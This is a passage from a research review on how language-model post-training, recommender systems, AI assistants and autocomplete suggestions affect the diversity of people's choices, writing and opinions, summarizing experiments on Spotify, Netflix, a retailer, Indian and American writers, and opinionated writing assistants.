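Equally good answers share the same second factor, so only the first matters. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, squaring and rescaling these probabilities gives 66%, 24% and 11%, and the effective number of jokes falls from 2.6 to 2.0. If α is four times β, the first joke rises to 92% and the effective number falls to 1.2. If the penalty is weak, raters' slight preference for the familiar joke is enough to cause this, even if none of them dislikes the rarer ones.

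To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which an untuned model had assigned a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure probability.

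This is good evidence that raters reward typical text, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, so the more probable answer may deserve its higher rating. Typicality bias in preference data also can't explain the drop from 45.4% to 20.8% in Tülu 3, because that drop happened before preference training began.

### Why more random wording adds few ideas

Raising the temperature may not reverse typicality bias, which concentrates probability on the likeliest answers. At temperature T, the program raises each possible next word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, but the gaps between likely and unlikely words can be too large for this to help. When asked to choose evenly among several options, the models in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) picked the same one more than 94% of the time. For some prompts,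 the odds were over a million to one, and a temperature of 2 would still leave them at about 1,100 to one.

Temperature also acts on every word, while an idea may depend on only a few of them. Once a model has written "river", random choices of later words mostly produce different descriptions of a river. A temperature high enough to make "glacier" a likely alternative to "river" would also put wrong words into the rest of the sentence.

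In Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average distance between ideas only from 0.618 to 0.679, and settings above 1 often produced nonsense. Generating ideas in batches instead of in separate sessions increased the distance by nearly four times as much.

Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which excludes words far less likely than the top candidate, but 81% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues object that human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

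Asking a model for several answers at once produces more variety than asking for one at a time, which suggests that post-training hides much of a model's variety without removing it. Zhang and colleagues ask for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. It kept the diversity of Tülu 3's poems at around 30% after preference training. It is less clear whether the probabilities matter. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems, the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers.

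### From narrow options to what people write

An audit sends every model the same prompt, but users describe their own circumstances. Terwiesch and colleagues added randomly generated personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, to GPT-4o's prompts. The average distance between its ideas rose from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the 0.773 for the students' ideas. When they asked GPT-4o for new solutions to problems that students had identified, the average distance was 0.739.

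General requests for creativity help less. Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and original and promised them $200 for the highest score. This raised the distance between the models' lists of uses from 0.459 to 0.576, which was still well below the 0.738 for people. Schaeffer and colleagues' most effective rewordings cut the share of the most common metaphor from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

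People can also reject or rewrite an option. A user who takes the river metaphor may still turn it into a flood that destroys the family farm. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out what users do with the options.

But if users share the raters' preference for familiar text, they may see five different metaphors and still mostly choose the river.

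## Field evidence from recommender systems

Companies that run recommender systems record both what a menu offers and what people choose from it, whereas audits show only what it offers. Some of these companies have randomly assigned users to different recommendations, which separates the effect of the menu from differences in taste. Most of these experiments report how varied each person's choices are separately from how varied choices are across people.

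### Recommendations compared with none

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2019) reports an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, about a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item. Another tenth saw products also bought by people who had bought the item, and the rest saw no panel. The experiment included 1,138,238 users, of whom 16,774 bought something.

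Both panels used collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on what customers chose and uses no information about the products themselves. It treats two items as similar if many of the same customers chose both, and suggests the items most similar to the one on the screen and to the customer's earlier choices. Suppose that of 200 people who bought a certain tent, 60 also bought a head torch and 3 bought a star atlas. The next person who looks at the tent sees the torch. People looking at sleeping bags and camping stoves see it too, because buyers of those items also bought it. All these shoppers discover the same torch, even though it may be new to each of them.

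The purchase-based panel raised the number of items per buyer from 2.44 to 2.56. The view-based panel had no clear effect on purchases but raised the number of items viewed by 11%.

Sales became more concentrated under both panels. With the purchase-based panel, the Gini coefficient of concentration rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pet products and from 0.85 to 0.90 for films, music and books, but stayed at 0.74 for clothing. The increase was statistically significant in seven of sixteen departments with the purchase-based panel and in four with the view-based one. Neither panel significantly reduced concentration in any department. These results are for sales grouped by subcategory, such as speakers or desktop computers. When Lee and Hosanagar analyzed sales of individual products instead, they found significant increases in concentration in all sixteen departments.

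They found no consistent change in individual diversity, but most buyers bought only one item during the experiment, so the data could hardly have shown one. The links between subcategories are more informative. With the purchase-based panel, each of the top five subcategories shared customers with 52 others on average, compared with 36 without a panel. The same panel raised the combined market share of the top five from 10% to 14.5%. Customers were therefore exploring more kinds of products but converging on the same ones, as Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted from simulations.

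Less popular products also sold more with the panels than without them. They lost market share because popular products gained even more.

The experiment hardly tested what happens when a recommender learns from choices it has influenced. The system retrained every three days, but it used data from the whole site, where more than three-quarters of visitors saw no recommendations.

### Personalized recommendations compared with a list of hits

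Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found a different pattern on Spotify. Their experiment ran for two weeks in 2019 and included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a model chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic data. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

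Holtz and colleagues found that personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried podcasts. They measured individual diversity with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all of a person's streams fall into one category and rises as the streams spread more evenly over more categories. Among people who streamed something, entropy was 11.5% lower with personalization. Collective diversity rose, and listeners' mixes of categories differed from the average mix by 6% more on the researchers' measure. Streams also spread more evenly over podcasts, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.692 to 0.642.

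The 11.5% figure comes from comparing different kinds of listeners, since the personalized shelf attracted people who would otherwise have streamed no podcasts. If we include everyone and count people who streamed no podcasts as zero, average individual diversity rose by 21%. Holtz and colleagues also estimated that individual diversity fell among people who would have streamed a podcast with either shelf. But the shelf disappeared after a user's first stream, and the people it attracted streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each. The result therefore describes people's first few podcasts and may not hold for their long-term listening.

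Personalization can therefore do the reverse of what the shared moon theme did to the four poets. Suppose a list of hits leads four people to consume the same two items, A and B. A personalized recommender then gives each person only the item that suits them best, which is a different one of A, B, C and D for each. Each person now consumes one item instead of two, while the group as a whole consumes four instead of two.

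### The choice of baseline

Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the retailer's to different algorithms, settings and diversity measures. Different measures can't fully explain it, because the same measure, the Gini coefficient, rose at the retailer and fell on Spotify. What users saw without the recommendations probably matters more. The retailer's recommendations filled an otherwise empty space, while Spotify's replaced a list of hits.

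In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) show how much a recommender's measured effect on diversity can depend on the baseline. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users and simulated what people would watch under other recommenders. They measured concentration as the sum of squared shares, whose inverse is the effective number of titles. Compared with the current system, showing everyone the most popular titles would raise this sum by 42.5%, reducing the effective number of titles by about 30%. Random recommendations would lower the sum by 2.5%. The current recommender therefore makes viewing much more diverse than a list of hits would, but slightly less diverse than random recommendations would.

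Personalization alone does not prevent concentration. Matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering that Netflix relied on a decade ago, would raise the sum by 37.5%, nearly as much as the list of hits would. Lee and Hosanagar's panels used an even older method, published in 2001, so their results may not apply to current recommenders.

The results also depend on how concentration is measured. In these simulations, the Gini coefficient never changed by more than 1.1%. It compares the shares of all roughly 7,000 titles, while the sum of squared shares depends mostly on the biggest hits. The simulations' accuracy depends on the model, but its predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomized experiment.

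In a much larger experiment, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix introduced it. The improvements lowered concentration, measured as the sum of squared shares, by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers who received the improvements also played 1.2% more distinct titles on average, partly because they watched more overall.

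Most of the gains went to moderately popular titles, those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of plays. The bottom half barely gained. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to recommenders recommending hits when they have too little data on a less popular title. Improved algorithms need less data to find a title's audience, but the least popular titles still generate too little. All six authors worked at Netflix during the project.

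| Experiment | Baseline | Range of one person's choices | Range across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, online shop, 2013 | No recommendations | No consistent change | Narrower |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts, 2019 | Popular podcasts for each demographic group | Narrower among listeners | Wider |
| Aridor and colleagues, video, 2025 | Earlier version of the same recommender | Slightly more titles | Slightly wider |

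Only the retail experiment had a group without recommendations. The other two show that some recommenders concentrate choices less than others, but not whether people would choose more widely without recommendations. The effect may also depend on the setting. In simulations from *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), heavier use of the same recommenders made individual consumption much more varied with data from the music service Last.fm but changed it only slightly with data from Amazon.

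### Effects that outlast an experiment

On Spotify, most of the effects shrank quickly or disappeared after the two-week experiment ended. The recommendations stayed fixed throughout, so the system could not respond to what people chose from them.

A recommender that keeps learning can turn a temporary change into a lasting one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

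Luo and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the recommender's data. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had little data to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the system then recommended more of this content. A recommender can miss any taste this way if it seldom shows the relevant items and treats the lack of clicks as a lack of interest. The experiment measured use, not diversity, but it suggests that a study of two weeks of fixed recommendations can miss an important part of the effect.

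### What observational studies add

Usage records can cover years, but people decide for themselves how much to rely on recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Studies that count every click on a recommendation attribute roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity to recommenders, which probably overstates their effect.

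In *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui and colleagues compared people who followed recommendations on MovieLens, a film-rating site, with people who ignored them. The range of recommended films narrowed slightly over time, but the range of films people watched narrowed less among those who followed the recommendations. This is weak evidence that recommendations protect variety, because people who enjoy trying unfamiliar films may also be more willing to follow suggestions.

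Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) found a less favourable pattern in Spotify data. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary, people listened to more varied music when they chose it themselves than when algorithms did. Users whose listening became more varied over time also moved away from algorithmic recommendations. But their interests may have changed before they moved away. Someone who becomes curious about jazz, for example, may start searching for it because the recommender still offers rock.

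Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of users' tastes from that of the algorithm in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They created more than 150 Google accounts and had bots watch videos from real users' histories. Some bots then kept watching what the user had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed only recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. This suggests that partisan viewing came more from people's own choices than from the recommender. However, the study measured political slant, which doesn't show how varied a person's viewing is, since someone could watch a very narrow range of moderate videos.

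### Assistants that return short lists

AI assistants now recommend products, restaurants and sights, often in much shorter lists than a shop or streaming service displays. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, compared such lists with nearly all the places they could have included. He counted 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. He then collected 2,208 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity to 96 questions written from the viewpoint of imagined customers, such as a remote worker who needs a quiet café or a couple planning a date.

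The assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Even among those with at least fifty customer ratings, 72.6% never appeared. But the most recommended venue received only 1.9% of all recommendations. The variety of customers probably helped spread the recommendations, because repeated general requests can produce much narrower results. Pitenin cites a study by Spennemann (2026) in which a model kept naming about five of roughly 2,000 German Christmas markets when asked about them repeatedly.

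Each pair of assistants had 10 to 14 of their twenty most recommended venues in common (33% to 54% of the distinct venues on the two lists combined). Pitenin describes this agreement as low, but it is a lot of overlap for an area with thousands of venues. Switching assistants would therefore change only part of the menu.

Venues with more reviews, their own website or listed prices were more likely to appear, while a higher star rating made no clear difference. The assistants seem to favour places that are well documented online. Recommenders similarly fall back on popular items when they lack data, although their data are past choices rather than web pages. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026), an overview of travel recommenders, warns of the same bias for tourist sights, because web text covers famous attractions too heavily.

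Pitenin did not observe where anyone went, and had no comparison with the venues that tourists find through maps, guidebooks or friends. Those venues might also make up only a small part of the market. Norly, the company that funded and conducted the study, has a commercial interest in its subject.

In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) observed what 348 participants chose when asked to pick 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order. For others, ChatGPT chose the order, with or without information about the participant. The order made almost no difference to how varied or how popular their choices were. But everyone could browse the whole catalogue, so the study provides little evidence about how people choose from a list of five restaurants drawn from thousands.

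Letting the AI make the choice had a much larger effect. An agent that knew nothing about the participants picked items that were far more popular than the ones they chose themselves (a standardized difference of 2.20). An agent given a 20-line summary of a participant's ChatGPT history picked items that were less popular than the participant's own choices, but its picks for each person were less varied than the uninformed agent's.

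A second dataset, from 1,000 Facebook users, showed a similar tradeoff. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed, and Matz and colleagues compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. Giving GPT-4o information about the user reduced the shift towards popular pages (from 0.21 to 0.08 standard deviations) but increased the loss of topic variety (from 0.21 to 0.31). Popularity measures collective diversity only indirectly, since a thousand people could all choose the same obscure film. The loss of individual variety resembles what happened on Spotify.

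Large-scale data on AI shopping assistants cover use and sales more than diversity. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. Older people and women adopted its assistant at higher rates. A simple comparison of trips booked by people who do and don't use the assistant would therefore mix its effect with differences between the two groups.

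Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, avoided this problem by running randomized experiments on an online retail platform. According to Columbia Business School, the features they tested included improved search, chatbots that answer questions before a purchase, and richer product descriptions. These features led more shoppers to buy, and smaller and newer sellers gained disproportionately. That could spread sales across more sellers, whereas in the 2013 retail experiment popular products gained most. But shoppers could still converge on the same products from those smaller sellers.

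### From existing items to generated text

Writing assistants share some of these mechanisms. A suggestion that is new to each writer can still make writers more alike if they all receive it, just as many shoppers can discover the same product. Personalization may make different people's texts less alike while keeping each person closer to their usual subjects. A tool that learns from accepted suggestions also gets little information about phrases it never offers.

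The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to writing tools. A recommender can help people find things they didn't know existed, but neither it nor the user can change the items in its catalogue. Everyone who picks a film gets the same film, while writers who accept the same suggested opening can continue it in different ways. A writing tool could also in principle offer every person a different sentence, although the audits show that language models often repeat themselves.

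Convergence also does more harm in writing than in what people watch or buy. People who watch the same series don't make it worse for each other and may enjoy talking about it, but essays that repeat the same argument add little to the first one. Recommenders affect what others can choose only indirectly, by changing which films or products are worth making. Text written with an assistant is immediately available for other people to read and for later models to train on.

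Studies of writing tools also need a different baseline from studies of recommenders. Netflix can learn a lot by comparing its recommender with last year's version, because its subscribers will always need some way to search thousands of titles. The natural baseline for a writing tool is people writing without suggestions, since they have always been able to do so.

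## Experiments with autocomplete and suggested phrases

Autocomplete suggests how to continue a text as someone writes it. Researchers can turn it off for randomly chosen writers or tasks to see what people write without it. Some experiments measure how suggestions change wording, and others measure how they change the opinions people express and hold.

### Phone keyboards and email

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, studied a phone keyboard that suggested phrases for restaurant reviews. They first checked whether such a system would favour praise or criticism without being designed to. Because online reviews are mostly favourable (restaurants in their Yelp data averaged 3.59 stars out of 5), they trained the system on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating. They then replayed existing reviews up to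 a chosen point and asked people whether the system's next phrase or the reviewer's own was more positive.

At the start of a sentence, people judged the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. In the middle of a sentence, they did so in 112 of the 184 cases where they saw a difference. Single-word suggestions had no clear slant. Arnold and colleagues were not sure why balanced training data produced positive phrases, but they pointed out that some angry reviews start with praise.

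They then deliberately skewed the suggestions to be positive or negative, and people wrote more positive reviews with the positive suggestions. Because everyone received suggestions, the experiment could not show how much either kind changed what people would have written without them.

The same three researchers added that baseline in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020). They asked 109 people to write captions for twelve photographs each. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and for the remaining four, showed them only when its prediction confidence was high. The researchers counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. This measure depends only on the text, so they could also apply it to captions written without suggestions.

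Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer unpredictable words. For a photograph of a baseball game, for example, a writer might put "man" instead of "hitter". Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* adds that the captions used fewer colour words. In his dissertation, Arnold (2020) concluded that suggested phrases made writing even more predictable than suggested words did.

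This measure compares each caption with the keyboard's predictions, not with other people's captions. Everyone captioned the same photographs with the same keyboard, so more predictable captions were probably also more alike. But more predictable captions aren't always more alike, as a later study illustrates. In *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021), a model suggested rewrites for parts of people's drafts. Their captions became longer and used more varied word sequences, but were more predictable to a language model on average. Predictability also varied less from caption to caption. The paper interprets this as people writing more alike, but that doesn't follow, because "a dog chases a ball" and "a woman reads a book" can be equally predictable without sharing any content.

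### More suggestions at a time

A longer menu gives writers more phrases to choose from, but it may also lead them to use the menu more. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people wrote four emails each, such as wishing a manager happy birthday or confirming a job interview. They wrote one email without suggestions, one with a single suggestion at a time, one with three and one with six. The suggestions were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained further on about 236,000 business emails.

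| Suggestions shown at a time | Share of lists from which people took and kept a phrase | Suggested words per email | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 196 seconds |
| One | 10% | 14.7 | 188 seconds |
| Three | 15% | 21.5 | 209 seconds |
| Six | 19% | 19.7 | 247 seconds |

Emails averaged 46 words and did not become significantly longer with suggestions, so the suggested words mostly replaced words people would have typed themselves. About a third of the text came from the menu when it showed one suggestion at a time, and about 45% when it showed three.

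Buschek and colleagues also looked for the four-word phrases whose frequency changed most. In the birthday emails, phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with suggestions as without. Phrases containing "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common without suggestions. These extremes overstate the typical change, but they show stock phrases displacing other wordings. Few writers seem to have noticed, since native English speakers typically disagreed that the suggestions had led them to use words they would not otherwise have used, and non-native speakers were typically neutral.

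The acceptance rates allow a rough estimate of whether longer lists make people more likely to choose the same phrase. When the list had three suggestions, people took the first 7.3% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 4.0%. If two people saw the same list and chose independently, the probability that both would take the same phrase is the sum of the squares of those figures, or 1.0%. The probability is also 1.0% with a single suggestion that people take 10% of the time, and about 0.7% with six suggestions. By this estimate, people accept suggestions more often from a list of three than when they see only one, but two people are no more likely to accept the same phrase. The true probabilities are probably higher, because real choices aren't independent and a phrase that suits one writer is likely to suit another.

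A system can also write without waiting for the user to choose. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022), 18 people wrote birthday greetings and holiday texts on their phones. They typed some texts without AI help and wrote others by choosing from three suggested phrases of eight to twelve words. For the remaining texts, GPT-2 added about one word per second until the user stopped it to make changes. People edited more when GPT-2 wrote continuously, but felt less like the text's authors.

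Participants wrote longer texts with both versions than without suggestions, whereas suggestions had shortened the captions in Arnold and colleagues' experiment. The length of the suggestions may explain the difference. A suggested word mainly saves the writer from typing a word they need anyway, while a ten-word phrase can add a detail they had not planned. The study had too few participants (18) to estimate how much their texts converged, though they felt that both versions had influenced their wording.

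### What later models changed

The system that suggested phrases for restaurant reviews predicted each word from the four words before it. GPT-2 could use much more of the text, but its suggestions often didn't fit what the writer was trying to say, and a quarter of Buschek and colleagues' participants wanted better ones. Later models follow written instructions, so a researcher or company can tell them what the user is writing about and which position to take. These models can also complete an argument instead of a stock phrase.

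The complaints about poor suggestions are therefore out of date, and the measurements of how much time suggestions save or add probably are too. There is still reason to expect convergence, because autocomplete still offers likely continuations. Post-training may even have made convergence more likely, since audits have found that it concentrates a model's answers on fewer options. The experiments below used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (2024), so their results are more relevant to current tools, but the effects may be larger or smaller today.

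### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) compared people's texts with one another as well as with a model's predictions. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person responded in English to four prompts, writing at least 50 words for each. Three prompts were about the person's favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was to write an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

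Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever these participants paused for a tenth of a second, the program requested a continuation of up to ten words, which they could accept with the tab key. They had to type at least one character before seeing another suggestion, so nobody could produce a whole essay just by pressing tab. The instructions to GPT-4o gave the essay topic but mentioned no country.

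The participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions, but each could be as long as ten words, so on average 53% of the characters in Indian essays and 42% of those in American essays came from GPT-4o.

Agarwal and colleagues computed the embedding similarity of every pair of essays on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when neither writer had suggestions and 0.54 when both did. Essays also became more alike within each country. The table gives each increase in standard deviations, relative to pairs in which neither writer had suggestions.

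| Pair of writers | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|
| Two Indians, both with suggestions | 0.26 |
| Two Americans, both with suggestions | 0.33 |
| An Indian and an American, both with suggestions | 0.44 |
| An Indian with suggestions and an American without | 0.22 |
| An American with suggestions and an Indian without | 0.12 |

Agarwal and colleagues take the difference between the last two rows as evidence that the suggestions moved Indians towards American writing more than they moved Americans towards Indian writing. But the Indians also relied more on GPT-4o, and that alone would probably have moved them further. Buschek and colleagues found that non-native English speakers accept more suggestions than native speakers, and English is not the first language of most Indians. Both figures are also positive, so Americans with suggestions became slightly more like Indians who wrote alone.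 This would make sense if GPT-4o moved everyone towards essays that resemble most others on the topic but are closer to American habits than to Indian ones.

These results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the tests treat every pair of essays as independent. The baseline comparison between countries uses 2,784 pairs, but only 53 people wrote the essays.

In a second analysis, which did not compare essays in pairs, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country from the embedding of an essay. Its accuracy was 90.6% for essays written without suggestions and 83.5% for essays written with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions, so the classifier could barely tell the two countries apart. The emails don't mention favourite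 dishes or festivals, so the two groups must have become more alike in how they asked for leave and what reasons they gave. However, the classifier had only 65 of these emails, so its exact accuracy is uncertain.

Better grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries, as measured by an automatic checker. Vocabulary did converge, however. Without suggestions, Indians repeated words within an essay more often than Americans did, but with suggestions this difference disappeared. Suggestions therefore made the vocabulary within each Indian essay more varied, while making essays by different people more alike.

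GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. These suggestions changed people's topics much less than one might expect.

| Choice by Indian writers | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi as favourite food | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |
| Christmas as favourite festival | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| An Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |

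These differences are too small to rule out chance. None of the Indian participants ended up writing about the first public figure GPT-4o suggested.

The details changed more clearly. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, decorating the house with earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and happiness. In essays on biryani, "rich flavors and spices" replaced regional recipes and side dishes. Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they can't show how common the effect was. The examples suggest that people can reject the topic on a menu and still describe their own in its generic terms.

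### Suggestions that argue for a position

Autocomplete can also suggest opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without assistance. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

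The researchers set the temperature to 0.85 and penalized repetition, so the suggestions varied in wording, but most still supported the same position. Other people read a sample of GPT-3's suggestions and judged that 86% of the full sentences supported the intended position.

About 500 judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence participants submitted. Compared with the unassisted group, people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 for bad to 1 for good, each version shifted the average by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

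Part of this shift could be due to convenience, because accepting a sentence is quicker than writing one. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. This comparison doesn't show whether people accepted suggestions out of haste or agreement, since those who accept more suggestions also finish sooner. But most participants did not let GPT-3 write the post for them. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and about a quarter accepted no suggestions at all.

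After writing, participants answered a survey about their own views. Of those who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half as much as the writing had shifted.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs.

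In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who had autocomplete were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone.

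The fixed list had a weaker effect than autocomplete even though both groups saw arguments for testing, so new information can't fully explain the shift. Seeing the arguments while writing adds to their influence, perhaps because people put them into their own essays, as the researchers propose, or simply because autocomplete shows arguments repeatedly and at the moment a writer is looking for one.

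The second experiment measured attitudes weeks before the writing task and again after it, so it could track how far each person moved as well as compare groups. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. People who received suggestions moved towards its position, while people without them did not move.

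Neither warning participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. In both experiments, most people were unaware of the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Jakesch and colleagues had found that only 10% of participants who agreed with the view GPT-3's suggestions favored noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

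The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. Because these people chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the unassisted group from the start. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none were more sceptical of testing than average, and comparing them with the unassisted group would understate how far they moved. Their attitudes changed even though they accepted no suggestions, much as designers in fixation experiments copy features of an example they were told to avoid.

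Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have just written, or infer their attitudes from it. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. The last explanation best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, though the suggestions may also have influenced what they wrote. The experiments measured attitudes soon after writing, so they can't show whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with daily use.

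### Why a shift in opinion is not the same as homogenization

Mor Naaman, who worked on both of these studies and on the one with Indian and American writers, told Science News that AI can homogenize thoughts as well as words. The two opinion studies measured whether the average attitude moved towards the model's position. Homogenization means that people's attitudes move closer to each other, and either change can happen without the other.

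Suppose three people rate their support for standardized testing at 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, and they all use an assistant whose suggestions favor a 5. The table shows three ways their average could rise by half a point, about the size of the shift in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment.

| | Ratings | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the assistant | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
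| Everyone moves up by half a point | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Everyone moves a sixth of the way to 5 | 1.67, 2.5, 3.33 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Only the most favourable person moves | 1, 2, 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A shift in attitudes towards a model's position lowers diversity if everyone moves the same fraction of the way there, because their differences shrink by that fraction. Diversity stays the same if everyone moves by the same amount, and rises if only people who already lean towards the model respond to it. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who agreed with GPT-3 accepted more of its suggestions, so it is not safe to assume that people move in proportion to their distance from the model's position. Comparing the spread of attitudes before and after writing would show which pattern applies, and the second of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments measured attitudes at both times.

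The effect on diversity also depends on how popular the model's position already is. Suppose people can only be for or against a proposal, and the model's suggestions raise support by ten percentage points. If support rises from 20% to 30%, the effective number of positions increases from 1.5 to 1.7, because the minority has grown. If support rises from 70% to 80%, the effective number falls from 1.7 to 1.5. Suggestions that favor the majority position therefore narrow the range of opinion, while those that favor a minority position widen it until that position becomes the majority view.

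People may also use models with different positions. Jakesch and colleagues' two assistants each moved written opinions by 0.29, in opposite directions, and opinions had a standard deviation of about 0.58. If each assistant left the spread among its own users unchanged, combining equal numbers of both groups would raise the standard deviation to about 0.65, so the whole population would disagree more than before.

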